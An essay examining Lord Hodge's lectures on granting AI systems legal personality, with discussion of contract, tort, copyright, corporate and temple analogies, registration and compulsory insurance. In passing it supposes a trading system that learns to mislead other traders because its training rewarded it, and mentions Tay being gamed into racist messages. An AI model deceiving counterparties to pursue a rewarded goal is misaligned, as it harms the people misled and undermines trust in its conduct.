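# Lord Hodge on legal personality for artificial intelligence

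## What Lord Hodge suggested and the legal gaps behind it

Lord Hodge is a Scottish judge who sat on the UK Supreme Court from 2013 to 2025. In lectures between 2019 and 2023, he suggested that the law could make an AI system a legal person. He offered this, without ever campaigning for it, as one option for settling who is bound by a deal, who pays for harm and who owns what a machine makes when machines act on their own.

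Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in law, such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Every human being has it, and lawyers call human beings natural persons to distinguish them from persons that the law creates, such as companies. Suppose a bakery company owns a van, and its driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while making a delivery. The van belongs to the company, not its shareholders, and if the cyclist sues the company and wins, it must pay her from its own funds. Even if every shareholder sells up the next day, the company still owns the van and owes her the money. None of this requires anyone to believe that the company thinks or feels. In his lectures on the subject, Hodge was interested in this kind of personality and did not discuss whether a machine might be conscious or deserve rights for its own sake.

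That fits his career. The UK Supreme Court's official biography, *Lord Hodge*, says he did commercial and intellectual property work as a judge in Scotland between 2005 and 2013. Before that, he spent six years as a part-time member of the Scottish Law Commission, which recommends reforms of Scots law. He became Deputy President of the Supreme Court in January 2020 and retired on 31 December 2025, the date given in the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council's *Deputy President, The Right Hon Lord Hodge, to retire*.

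### Five lectures

Lord Hodge raised legal questions about AI before he suggested giving it legal personality. *Financial Technology* (Hodge, 2018), a speech he gave at a Shanghai law university on 26 October 2018, was mostly about Bitcoin, blockchain and regulation. Near the end he asked how the law would attribute a machine's independent decisions to the parties to a contract, who would be at fault when a computer's decision caused harm, and who would own intellectual property that a computer generated. He named the developer and whoever chose to use the system as candidates for liability, but did not mention making the machine itself a legal person.

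Less than five months later, on 14 March 2019, Hodge (2019) gave the idea its own section in *The Potential and Perils of Financial Technology*, delivered at the University of Edinburgh. The section is two paragraphs in a twenty-page text. He said that one option was "to explore whether to give a computer separate legal personality", which is cautious both because it is one option among others and because it proposes only looking into the matter. He was much firmer that there is "no reason in principle why the law cannot create such personality", but this is a claim about what lawmakers can do, and someone who thought the whole idea unwise could accept it. He supported the claim with three analogies (an office, a one-person company and a ruined temple), then sketched a registered machine backed by insurance, using tentative wording such as "could" and "would be possible".

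Three weeks later, on 4 April, Lord Hodge went back to raising legal personality as a question, in the weakest of his wordings. In *Law and technological change*, Hodge (2019) told an audience of commercial barristers in Edinburgh that liability might fall on developers or on users, and wondered whether it was fair to hold humans liable at all if AI systems write their own algorithms. He then asked, "Rather, should the AI system, like a corporation, be granted legal personality?" He did not answer this or his next question, about whether such a system should have to carry insurance and who should be liable if it had none.

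Lord Hodge set out the version he settled on in an address to government lawyers at Dover House, London, on 10 March 2020. "One possibility", Hodge (2020) said in *Technology and the Law*, "is to give an AI system, like a corporation, legal personality" and to require insurance with it. He then called for a body of law to allocate liability, "In addition, or alternatively", so those rules might accompany legal personality or replace it.

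On 30 November 2023, at De Montfort University in Leicester, Hodge (2023) repeated those two sentences word for word in *The Law and AI*. Much of the surrounding material was new, including discussion of ChatGPT, deepfakes and a European Union proposal to let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The unchanged wording suggests that he still thought legal personality worth mentioning but had not developed the idea further.

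Lord Hodge, if anything, narrowed the idea after first suggesting it. In March 2019 he offered legal personality as a response to "the various questions" that AI raised in finance, and he applied it to ownership as well as to harm. In the three later lectures he raised it only under tort (delict in Scotland), the law of wrongs for which a victim can claim without a contract. When he discussed property a page or so later, he asked who owns a machine's creations but did not mention personality again.

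He was more definite that Parliament, rather than the courts, would have to act. In March 2019 he said that it was "not practicable" to build a suitable regime for financial technology through case law. By 2020 he had softened this to "probably not practicable", but his reasoning was much the same. Judges fill small gaps between existing rules, one dispute at a time, and changes on this scale need consultation and policy-making that a court cannot carry out. He was therefore raising legal personality for a machine as something for Parliament to consider, not hinting at how he might decide a case.

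Hodge's latest known statement on the subject is the one he made at De Montfort. In *The Contribution of the Common Law and the Courts to Economic Prosperity*, a lecture given in Brunei on 25 February 2025, Hodge (2025) returned to technology and law and praised the common law as "nimble" beside slow-moving legislation, but did not mention personality for AI. The lecture was about economic growth, and his example was digital assets such as Bitcoin, which English judges had fitted into property law case by case. The omission is therefore not evidence that he had retreated from his suggestion.

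### The headlines of 2019

Most of the idea's early publicity came from Lord Hodge's March 2019 university lecture, and some of it was wrong. The worst case was the Solicitors Journal article *Supreme Court recommends endowing robots with 'legal personality'*. The Supreme Court had made no recommendation, and a judge's lecture has no legal force. On this point Hodge recommended only exploring an option, and he was talking about computers in financial services, not robots. The article's first sentence says only that Hodge "has suggested" the idea.

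Legal Futures' *Let robots own property, Supreme Court justice suggests* has a milder version of the same problem, because its headline is an imperative but the report beneath it is fair and includes the words "one option". McKinney's *Computers could own property, Supreme Court judge says*, on the website Legal Cheek, quotes in full the sentence about exploring. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Hodge suggests computers could be given legal personality* comes closest to what he said. The two headlines about property also omit that, in Hodge's sketch, a financial institution would own the machine that owned the property.

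### Contract: whose intention?

Ordinary automated contracts did not worry Lord Hodge. A "smart contract" in its simplest form is a program that does Y if X happens, and he compared it to a vending machine that releases a bottle when someone puts money in. English and Scottish judges decide what people have agreed by looking at their words and conduct, not their private thoughts, so people who knowingly trade through such a program have agreed to what it does. No court can halt the program halfway, so a victim of fraud has to ask for the property back afterwards, but existing law can probably deal with that.

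The legal gap appears when the programs on both sides can learn. Two banks might each set a learning system to get the best terms it can, and the systems might agree a deal containing a term that nobody at either bank has seen or would have thought of. Hodge put forward two possible answers in Edinburgh. One bank might object that "that wasn't the deal", or the law might treat everyone who willingly uses such systems as intending to be bound by the results. He did not choose between them, but he warned that letting financial institutions walk away from machine-made deals might cause chaos, which points towards the second answer. The law could adopt that answer without treating the machine as a person.

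Lord Hodge used a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, as an example in the Dover House lecture. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software designed by B2C2's director. When no market data came in, the software used a fail-safe price of 10 Bitcoin for 1 unit of Ethereum. In 2017 an oversight at Quoine stopped its own program from placing orders, which cut off the data and triggered the fail-safe. B2C2 sold Ethereum in 13 trades at 10 Bitcoin per unit, 250 times the market rate of 0.04. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

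Quoine argued that the contracts were based on a mistake. To test one version of that defence, the judges had to ask what B2C2 knew, but software had made B2C2's trades. They agreed that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, because the software always gave the same output for the same input. The majority asked whether the programmer, when he set the fail-safe price, knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept it. He did not, and Quoine lost. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned what had happened would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

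The workaround depends on a programmer whose thoughts are relevant to the trade. If a system has learned its own strategy, there may be no such thoughts. Hodge pointed out that the case had been this hard "even in the absence of autonomous computers", and he concluded that legislation would probably be needed. He never explained how legal personality would help with this problem. His Edinburgh sketch covers ownership, malfunction and claims by outsiders, but not whose intention forms the contract.

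### Tort: whose fault, and whose state of mind?

Firms that deal with each other through machines can agree in advance who bears a loss, but an outsider harmed by those dealings has no contract with them and has to rely on tort. Hodge said that tort liability can arise when someone intended harm or could foresee it, and their act or failure to act caused the loss. This is harder to show when a learning system is involved. The engineers who trained a trading system may not have foreseen the harmful trade or whom it would harm, and their employer's lawyer will argue that the system's decision, not theirs, caused the loss. Holding the machine to a standard of care does little to solve the problem either. Hodge joked about replacing the "reasonable man on the Clapham omnibus", the English courts' traditional standard for judging carelessness, with a "reasonable bot on the San Francisco tramcar".

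Fraud and conspiracy are harder still, because they depend on a state of mind. Suppose a bank's sales program tells a customer something false about an investment, and the customer buys it and loses money. If an employee had made the statement, a court would ask whether the employee knew it was false or did not care. The program has no knowledge or belief that the law recognises, and the bank's staff may not know the statement was made, so there may be nobody with the guilty mind that fraud requires. Lawyers call a case in which an AI system causes harm and no existing person is legally answerable a liability gap, and such gaps are easiest to see in deliberate business wrongs. Hodge added a complication peculiar to markets, where a business may lawfully ruin a rival by taking his customers, provided it stays within the rules. Somebody therefore has to decide which harms count as wrongs when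 a machine causes them.

Lord Hodge said the producer might be liable, as for a defective product, or the owner or operator might be. Liability might be strict, meaning that it applies however careful everyone was, or it might apply only where a natural person could reasonably have foreseen the risk. From April 2019 he also questioned whether it is fair to hold humans liable when a system writes its own algorithms. If that is unfair, and leaving the victim with nothing is unacceptable, someone or something else has to pay, and a machine with legal personality and an insurance policy could do so.

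Dunkley's reply to the March 2019 lecture, in *Fintech and the law*, disputed that the gap existed. Dunkley, then head of analytics at the law firm BLM, argued that people always design AI and are responsible for what it does. The reply used the example of AlphaGo Zero, the Google program that taught itself the board game Go. The program could not cheat because its makers had coded the rules so that it could make only legal moves. If a rogue programmer had made cheating possible, the programmer would be to blame. Dunkley reasoned in the same way that the intention behind a machine-made contract belongs to whoever designed, bought or ran the machine, and added that anyone who wanted a separate legal person could set up a shell company to own the code.

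I find this persuasive for contract and for plain carelessness, and much less so for fraud.

Unlike Go, a conversation or a financial market has no closed set of rules. Hodge's example in Edinburgh was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to come across as an inoffensive teenage girl. People worked out how to game its algorithms, and within 24 hours it was sending racist and neo-Nazi messages and Microsoft had to withdraw it. Nobody on the design team had taught it to do this. A court might well call the release careless, but fraud and conspiracy require knowledge or intention. The question was still open in July 2025, when *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, covered causation, the mental element and the choice of defendant under separate headings.

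### Property: who owns what a machine creates?

Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who undertakes the arrangements necessary for its creation. This rule is easy to apply when one person sets up and runs a program. It is harder to apply when a bank licenses a system from a developer and an analyst at the bank instructs it to draft a new form of contract. The developer trained the system, the bank paid for it and the analyst gave the instruction, so each can claim to have made the necessary arrangements. Hodge expected the rule to produce disputes, "particularly if a machine is involved in the arrangements". If a second AI system chose the task and started the first, there may be no person who made the arrangements.

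Patents raised a similar question, and by the time of the De Montfort lecture the Supreme Court had heard Dr Thaler's appeal about inventions he attributed to his machine. Hodge also expected a wider conflict between those who own a system's output and the novelists, photographers and actors whose work or likeness goes into it.

Legal personality would answer the narrower question of who owns what a machine creates. Under the arrangement Lord Hodge outlined in Edinburgh, the machine would own its output and a financial institution would own the machine, so nobody would have to work out who arranged for the output to be created. But Parliament could get nearly the same result by providing that the machine's owner also owns its output, and Hodge did not say why it would be worth putting a separate legal person between the two.

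## His analogies: an office, a one-person company and a ruined temple

Lord Hodge admitted in Edinburgh that the idea of a computer as a person "may sound far-fetched", but he reasoned that English law could in principle give a computer legal personality because English judges already accept legal persons that are not human beings. English law has long allowed an office to be a person. Since 1897 it has treated a company with one real owner as separate from that owner, and in 1991 an English court let a ruined Indian temple claim a stolen idol.

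Lord Hodge lists his analogies in one sentence, without the facts behind them. Those facts matter because human beings play a smaller part in each example than in the one before, and the examples do not all support him equally well.

### The office

A corporation sole is an office that is itself a legal person, separate from the human who holds it, and it continues when the holder changes. Most are church posts, but many of the UK's secretaries of state are also corporations sole. When a bishop dies, for example, a field he held as bishop still belongs to the office instead of going to his heirs, and the next bishop takes over with the same property and powers.

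The office is Hodge's example of a legal person with no body or mind of its own, which the law created for convenience. It continues to hold property and obligations as the people who occupy it come and go. A bank might want something similar for a trading system that outlasts the staff who set it up.

But a bishop makes every decision that the law attributes to the bishop's office. Hodge raised the question of personality because a learning system may produce a decision that no human made, and the corporation sole doesn't show how the law should treat such a decision.

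### The boot manufacturer's company

Hodge's "one-person" company comes from *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in November 1896 and the law reports published in 1897. In 1892 Aron Salomon, a leather merchant and boot manufacturer, sold his healthy business to a new company. The Companies Act 1862 required seven shareholders, so his wife, a daughter and four sons took one £1 share each, and Salomon held the other 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. As part of the price, the company also gave him £10,000 of debentures, which are debts secured on a company's assets and repaid before debts to ordinary creditors.

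Then a series of strikes hit the boot trade. Salomon had borrowed £5,000 from Edmund Broderip, using the debentures as security. The company failed to pay the interest, Broderip went to court, and a liquidator took over. Repaying Broderip would leave about £1,055, which Salomon claimed as the owner of the debentures. The company owed its unsecured creditors £7,733, and they would get nothing if Salomon's claim succeeded.

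The liquidator argued that the company was just Salomon under another name. The trial judge held that it was Salomon's agent and that he had to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal also ruled against him, calling the arrangement a scheme that Parliament had never meant to allow. One of its judges, Lord Justice Lopes, thought the Act called for seven members who each had "a mind and a will of their own" and were not one man's puppets. Salomon then appealed to the House of Lords as a pauper.

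Salomon won, and Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, said that "the sole guide must be the statute itself". The Act required seven shareholders but set no rule about how much each should hold, or why. Halsbury also thought the trial judge had contradicted himself. If the company existed, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and if it did not exist, Salomon had no agent. The courts must treat a validly registered company "like any other independent person".

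*Salomon* is Hodge's best precedent for granting legal personality to AI systems through registration. The House of Lords asked whether Salomon had followed the registration rules and refused to consider whether the shareholders thought independently. Parliament could similarly write registration rules for AI systems, and a court could apply them without deciding whether a system understands anything.

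The judges, however, based the company's legal personality on an Act that Parliament had passed 34 years earlier, and there is no such Act for computers. This doesn't weaken Hodge's argument, since he wanted legislation anyway. A bigger difference is that Salomon ran the boot business throughout as managing director. The law separated his debts from the company's, at the expense of creditors owed £7,733, but it was clear who made the company's decisions.

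### The temple and the bronze

The ruined temple in Lord Hodge's analogy is a twelfth-century one at Pathur, in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu. According to an essay on the Indian culture website Brhat, based on Richard Davis's book *Lives of Indian Images*, a labourer named Ramamurti was digging beside the temple in 1976 when he found a hoard of bronze idols. Temple officials had buried them centuries earlier to protect them from invaders. Ramamurti sold one, a 67-kilogram figure of the god Shiva as Lord of the Dance, for 200 rupees and a promise of more.

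Smugglers took the bronze to London. A dealer there made up a history for it and sold it, along with three lesser works, to the Bumper Development Corporation of Calgary for £411,111. In August 1982 the police seized it from a conservator at the British Museum, and Bumper sued to get it back.

The Indian government could not itself claim to own the bronze, so it put forward other claimants: the state of Tamil Nadu, the temple, the temple's executive officer and, later, Shiva. The trial judge found that Shiva, represented by a sacred stone at the temple, had a strong claim, and so did the executive officer as custodian. According to The Caravan's *False Idols*, one argument in the case was that an idol remains a legal person however long it has been buried and however damaged it is.

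Bumper appealed and lost on 12 February 1991, according to Hinduism Today's *British Courts Free Siva Icon*. Accounts differ on who the legal person was. Hinduism Today reported that the god could sue, while Hodge and the published summary of *Bumper Development Corporation Ltd v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* refer to the temple. Either works for Hodge's analogy, since neither is a human being or a group of human beings.

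Indian law, not the English court, had made the temple a person. The Court of Appeal accepted that status out of comity, the respect that one country's courts show for another's laws. A temple in England could not have sued. Hodge was careful to say that the case recognised the temple's personality "in Indian law", but a listener could easily miss that qualification.

Hodge's description of the temple as "little more than a pile of stones" also comes from the case, where it helped explain why the temple was so awkward for English law. Lord Justice Purchas said in *Bumper* that English law restricts legal personality to "personified groups or series of individuals" and insists on "an essentially animate content". A company is a group of individuals, and a corporation sole is a series of them, such as successive bishops. Purchas's description therefore covers Hodge's other two examples but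 excludes the temple, and it would exclude a computer too. *Bumper* thus counts against English judges being able to grant a computer legal personality without a new statute, though Parliament could still drop the requirement for animate content.

*Bumper* may matter more if another country makes an AI system a legal person first. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, expects that other states would probably recognise that status. An English court might do so by following *Bumper*, and a foreign AI system could then bring a claim in London before Parliament had decided anything about British ones.

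### From "can" to "should"

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, agrees with Hodge that the law could give AI legal personality. In his 2020 article, he writes that there seems "little question" that a state could give an AI system some kind of personality, but that this does not show that it should. His draft book chapter *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) takes a firmer position. It argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but none has to, and all should refrain for now.

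Much of Chesterman's case concerns the comparison with companies, the one Hodge kept in his later lectures. Companies are groups of humans, and their decisions can ultimately be traced to the people who made them. Humans also build AI systems, but even the builders may be unable to explain what a system did. Making the system a legal person might therefore help them avoid responsibility.

The human link also affects how the law controls a company. If a court fines a bakery for sending out vans with bad brakes, the company pays, but the fine works because directors who want to keep their jobs get the brakes fixed. As Chesterman points out, a fine would deter an AI system only if its programming made it pursue economic gain without regard for the criminal law itself. Company law also generally keeps humans in charge. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed a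 program called Vital to its board. The appointment had no effect in Hong Kong law, and the managing partner later conceded that the firm only treated Vital as a board member with observer status.

Even the temple needed people to act for it. Its executive officer was a claimant alongside it, and the Indian government paid for the case. The temple won in court, but officials decided what happened to its property. When the bronze returned to India in 1991, it went into a guarded concrete vault with about a thousand other icons, where nobody worshipped it.

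Roman law has a closer, though uncomfortable, parallel on this point. A slave was not a legal person, but under an arrangement called *peculium* he could do business as something more than his master's agent. Chesterman reports that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have used this as an analogy for AI. Hodge's office, company and temple have legal personality but cannot act without humans, whereas the machine he had in mind would have legal personality and be able to act on its own.

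This hardly damages Hodge's argument, because he claimed only that legal personality for a machine is possible. A single example of a non-human legal person is enough to refute the claim that the law cannot create one, even if the example resembles a computer in no other way. And because a financial institution would own his machine, the law could still put pressure on the humans who run the institution.

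The objection is much stronger against an AI system with no humans behind it. Shawn Bayern, whose work Chesterman discusses, has argued that American business law may already allow someone to create this arrangement by setting up a limited liability company, adding an AI system as a member and resigning. Chesterman calls this a "somewhat tortured" reading of the law. If it worked, the result would be rather like Salomon's company, but with no human behind it.

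### What makes something a legal person?

Scholars were asking this about AI long before Hodge's lecture. Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) examined what a machine would have to be able to do. In the abstract, Solum called the question "only theoretical", because no program of the time was capable enough to justify a serious inquiry by a court. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, an article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, describes one of Solum's thought experiments about what the law might require before an AI system could serve as an independent trustee. A trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit, which requires judgement.

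The ruined temple in *Bumper* won its case, though it could not have done a trustee's work. Owning something takes no ability, but managing it does. Hodge's machine would therefore need no intelligence to own a copyright. It would need a good deal of intelligence to trade for a bank, and *Bumper* does not show that a legal person can do that without human help.

Hodge cited Jacob Turner's book *Robot Rules* (2019) several times in his lecture, including for a definition of AI as a non-natural entity's ability "to make choices by an evaluative process". He accepted this definition but preferred to define AI by the tasks it performs, which need not involve choice. He did not cite Turner in the section on legal personality, so there is no good reason to assume he shared Turner's views on that subject.

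Chesterman distinguishes between instrumental reasons for making something a legal person, such as the usefulness of having someone to sue, and inherent reasons, which are about what the thing deserves. Hodge's reasons were all instrumental. His argument also fits the fiction and concession theories, under which a company is a person because the law chooses to make it one. Lord Halsbury similarly called the company an "artificial creation of the Legislature". The rival realist theory holds that companies exist as real entities before the law recognises them. A realist would want to know what an AI system is like before agreeing that a statute should make it a person.

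If usefulness is all that matters, Parliament also has to decide which rights and duties the new person would have. Chesterman observes that a thing either is a legal person or is not, but that the rights and duties this involves vary widely. For example, Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights without obligations. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, treat legal personality as a category that holds together bundles of rights and duties.

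In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues go further and propose separating the rights and duties in the bundle. They say their position resembles the one in Kurki's chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), but they put more weight on how much the bundle can vary. For instance, an AI system could make contracts and face penalties without anyone giving it a vote or believing it is conscious.

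Leibo and colleagues' main example is a ship. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, the victim can sue the ship itself. If the owner does not come to court and pay, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software. They contrast the ship with New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and its legal personality mainly concerns what people owe to it.

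The ship suits Hodge's purpose better than any of the examples he chose. It is property that can do serious damage, and victims sue it to get compensation. But whether the ship is really a legal person is debatable. On another view, suing it is just a way to reach the assets of an owner who cannot be found. If that is right, the law could allow the same procedure for AI systems without making them persons.

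The rights and duties in the bundle are also harder to separate than they look. A machine's duty to pay damages doesn't help a victim unless the machine can own money or someone else pays on its behalf. Chesterman argues that if a central fund paid, personality would be "a mere formality".

Hodge's own bundle of rights and duties was little more than ownership and liability, and he did not say who would act for the machine in court. A company has directors to instruct its lawyers, and the temple had its executive officer. The bank that owns the machine is the obvious candidate, but it would have a conflict of interest in any dispute with the machine over who owned a copyright or who should pay a victim.

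## How a registered and insured machine would work, and what stands in the way

Lord Hodge set out his plan for the machine in four sentences, in Edinburgh in March 2019. He said the law could make a machine a legal person by registering it. A financial institution could own the machine, and the machine could own the intellectual property it created. The machine or its owner would have to carry insurance against claims by third parties. The owner's licence, or financial regulation in general, could also make the owner responsible for malfunctions, for example if the owner had helped to design the algorithm.

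### What each step would do

Registration would fix the moment when the machine became a person and give a victim somebody to sue. This works well for a company, which exists only because it is registered. It is harder to decide what counts as a single piece of software, because a bank may run forty copies of one trading program, retrain it every month and scrap it within a year. Parliament would have to decide whether each copy is a separate person, and whether a retrained program still owes the old one's debts.

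If a registered machine drafts a new form of contract, the machine owns the copyright and the bank that owns the machine benefits. Hodge offered this as an answer to disputes over who owns a computer's work, but he did not mention that the machine's creditors could claim its property. A bank with a valuable copyright at stake would therefore want to transfer it out of the machine's ownership before anything went wrong. Insolvency law has rules against putting a company's assets beyond its creditors' reach, and a registered machine would need them too.

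The compulsory insurance would cover the machine's liability to third parties in tort and restitution. Under the law of restitution, people must return gains they have no right to keep, such as a payment sent to the wrong account. Hodge left out claims for breach of contract, presumably because firms that deal with the machine can bargain over that risk in advance.

Liability insurance normally pays only when the insured person is liable, and the Edinburgh sketch doesn't specify when a machine would be liable. If a victim had to prove that the machine was careless or meant to deceive, the difficulties about a program's state of mind would return. Hodge dealt with this in the later version, at Dover House in 2020, where he spoke of insurance "against harm caused without fault". That points to no-fault liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone was careless or intended it.

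The owner's responsibility is the vaguest part of the plan. Hodge said that a licence or regulation "could" impose it, and he mentioned only malfunctions. But a trading system that learns to make money by misleading other traders may be doing exactly what its training rewarded. Parliament would also have to say whether victims could sue, because a regulator might fine a bank for breaching its licence without any of the money reaching them.

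### Who owes the other £38.8 million?

In a hypothetical case, a bank's registered trading system floods a market with orders. The price collapses, and a pension fund that has no dealings with the bank loses £40 million. A court finds the machine liable. The machine is insured for £1.2 million, the UK minimum that Hodge cited for property damage in motor insurance. The insurer pays that sum, leaving the fund £38.8 million short.

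If the law makes the bank, as owner, pay the rest, the fund recovers everything, provided the bank is solvent. The bank can then try to recover some of the money from whoever built the system. But the machine's legal personality adds very little to the fund's recovery, because a statute making banks pay for the losses their trading systems cause would have produced the same £40 million without a register.

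If the owner does not have to pay, the fund gets 3p in the pound plus whatever the machine owns. The machine may own nothing, because the bank may have been withdrawing the machine's profits every evening. The bank loses its trading system but keeps the profits it has already taken. Lawyers call the owner's protection a liability shield, meaning that a separate legal person owes the debt instead of its owner.

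The shield also affects what the bank does before the accident. Suppose £500,000 of extra testing would cut the chance of this loss by five percentage points. A bank liable for the full £40 million would save £2 million on average by testing, so the testing is well worth the cost. If the bank's side can lose only £1.2 million, the average saving falls to £60,000 and the bank has no financial reason to test. The other £1.94 million of benefit would have gone to strangers, who have no say in the decision.

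### How much cover, and who would sell it

Compulsory cover of £40 million would pay the pension fund in full, even with a shield in place. But Hodge doubted that anyone knew what figure to choose. He called the motor minimum "comparatively modest" and pointed out that financial transactions can cause losses on a very different scale. The figure is easy to change, since the regulation headed *Amendment of the Road Traffic Act 1988* raised the motor minimum from £1 million by substituting one sum for another. It is harder to find a level that protects victims and that firms can afford, and Hodge did not suggest one.

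He also asked how many insurers would offer such cover "in the absence of product standardisation and a legal certification process". An insurer can price cover for a car because thousands of similar cars have already had accidents. A bank's trading system may be the only one of its kind, and its behaviour may change after the insurer has set the premium.

Another part of the Edinburgh lecture suggests a further problem for insurers, although Hodge did not make the connection. He reported that algorithms made all the key decisions in 55% of trades on American stock markets and 40% of those on European ones. He also cited a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, about "herding", in which traders adopt similar machine-learning strategies and so amplify shocks. Insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents on the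 same day, but if forty registered machines made the same mistake in the same hour, their insurer would face forty claims at once.

New Zealand compensates people for personal injury through a no-fault scheme funded by levies and taxation. Hodge called a scheme like this a "non-starter" as an alternative to insurance for financial technology, because the economic losses could be much larger than the sums such a scheme pays for injuries.

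These are mostly problems with AI liability in general, not objections to making a machine a person. Hodge raised the amount of cover, the supply of insurance and the levy under delict and tort, before he discussed personality. All of these problems would also arise if the law left the machine as property and required the bank to insure it. Hodge said that "these questions can be answered".

The exception is a question Hodge asked three weeks later, in April 2019, about who is liable if a machine with legal personality lacks the insurance it should have. If the bank itself is legally responsible, it must compensate the victim even when its policy has lapsed, but if only the machine is responsible, the victim bears the loss unless Parliament makes the owner liable.

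### A car that is not a person

Parliament had already built much of this scheme for driverless cars without making any car a legal person. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, as it stood in April 2024, a minister must keep a list of vehicles that can safely and lawfully drive themselves. If a listed and insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the damage. An injured cyclist has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that anybody was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the cyclist, such as a manufacturer that supplied defective software, and the cyclist doesn't have to wait for that dispute to be settled.

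The Act also deals with policyholders who fail to install a software update that they know, or ought to know, is safety-critical. If the car hits the cyclist as a direct result, the insurer must still pay the cyclist, but it can reclaim the money from the policyholder as far as the policy allows. The same rule would suit a bank that puts off fixing its trading system.

One provision of the Act deals with victims who are partly to blame. Courts reduce a victim's damages by weighing the victim's fault against the defendant's, but an insurer has done nothing wrong and a car cannot be at fault in the ordinary sense. Parliament therefore told courts to treat the vehicle's behaviour as the fault of whoever has to pay. This is a legal fiction, as a company's personality arguably is, but a much smaller one, because it solves a single problem and gives the car no rights, duties or property.

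In Edinburgh, Hodge cited the Act as a model for no-fault insurance and said that the owner is liable if the vehicle is uninsured. In fact, the Act makes the owner liable only when the vehicle is exempt from compulsory insurance, as some vehicles of public bodies and the Crown are. If an ordinary owner has illegally let the policy lapse, these provisions make neither an insurer nor the owner liable, so the Act does not settle the question Hodge raised in April.

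A straight copy of the Act would also fail to help the pension fund. The Act covers death, injury and damage to property, and it caps property claims at the minimum that motor insurance must cover. The fund's loss is purely financial, so it would get nothing. Parliament would have to extend the scheme to such losses and choose a cap. But it would not have to make the trading system a legal person, and the Act makes personality look unnecessary for compensation alone. Personality would allow a machine to own things, which matters more for copyright than for accidents.

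### Why Hodge wanted a statute

Hodge turned to Parliament because, he said in Edinburgh, the judiciary lacks "the institutional competence" to create a suitable regime. In the pension fund's case, for example, a judge could decide whether the bank owes the fund £38.8 million, but could not set up a register of machines or ask insurers how much cover they would sell.

Dunkley doubted that judges could wait for legislation, because technology was moving far faster than regulation, Brexit was occupying Parliament, and cases would reach the courts before any statute did. Judges would therefore have to develop the ability to deal with such cases. However, Dunkley misquotes Hodge as saying that judges lack "institutional capacity". The error matters because training and better advice can increase a court's capacity but cannot give it the authority to impose compulsory insurance on an industry.

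Hodge's wording later moved somewhat closer to Dunkley's. In 2020 he said that judges had neither "the constitutional competence nor the resources". In his 2023 De Montfort lecture, he dropped the constitutional point and said that judges lacked the resources, or the opportunity when hearing individual cases. He still wanted legislation. Dunkley's prediction about timing is not an argument against a register or compulsory insurance, because a court forced to decide a case early would have neither.

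Hodge suggested a way to try out new rules before enacting them. In 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, came up with the "regulatory sandbox", in which firms test products on a small scale under its supervision and with money set aside to compensate customers. Hodge thought the sandbox could also test proposed rules of contract, tort and property law. He did not mention testing legal personality this way, but a trial might give insurers some of the claims history they lack. A machine registered in London will also trade with people in countries that may regard it only as software. Hodge warned that reform could not stop at the UK's borders, and suggested a model law or an international convention.

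### Would the machine shield its owner?

Dunkley would trace responsibility to the owner instead of giving the machine legal personality. If anyone needed a separate legal person, a shell company could hold the code. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes American companies that would similarly let software make contracts and own property.

But the shell company would leave the pension fund worse off than Hodge's machine would. If the bank puts its trading system into a subsidiary with £100 in its account, the subsidiary owes the £40 million and the fund may recover only £100. Hodge's machine would at least come with insurance. The fund needs a rule that makes the subsidiary's owner pay. Tracing the owner doesn't help, because everyone already knows who it is. Hodge's plan could include such a rule, and to that extent he and Dunkley agree.

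When a new kind of legal person runs out of money, its creditors may be unable to recover their debts from those behind it. In the 1980s the International Tin Council, an organisation that a group of states had set up with its own legal personality, ran up large debts while trying to support the world price of tin. The price collapsed and the Council could not pay. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords found no rule that made the members liable for the Council's debts. Courts occasionally look behind a company to the people who control it, but the judges had no precedent for doing so with a body like the Council. A registered machine would be just as novel, so if Parliament wants its owner to be liable, it should put that in the statute.

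Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, argues in *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) that the central problem with making a robot a legal person is that it would shield manufacturers and users from liability, much as a company protects its shareholders. This would remove their incentive to take care. Manufacturers will determine how autonomous products behave, because the same algorithm runs across a whole fleet, so they are best placed to prevent accidents and may be the only ones who can. Compulsory insurance helps only up to the limit of the policy. Wagner adds that there may be good arguments for capping what manufacturers owe, but that lawmakers should then impose a cap openly rather than through robot personhood.

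This objection is decisive against the version of the pension fund case in which the owner need not pay. It is much weaker against the version in which the owner must pay, and Hodge never said that the owner should be exempt.

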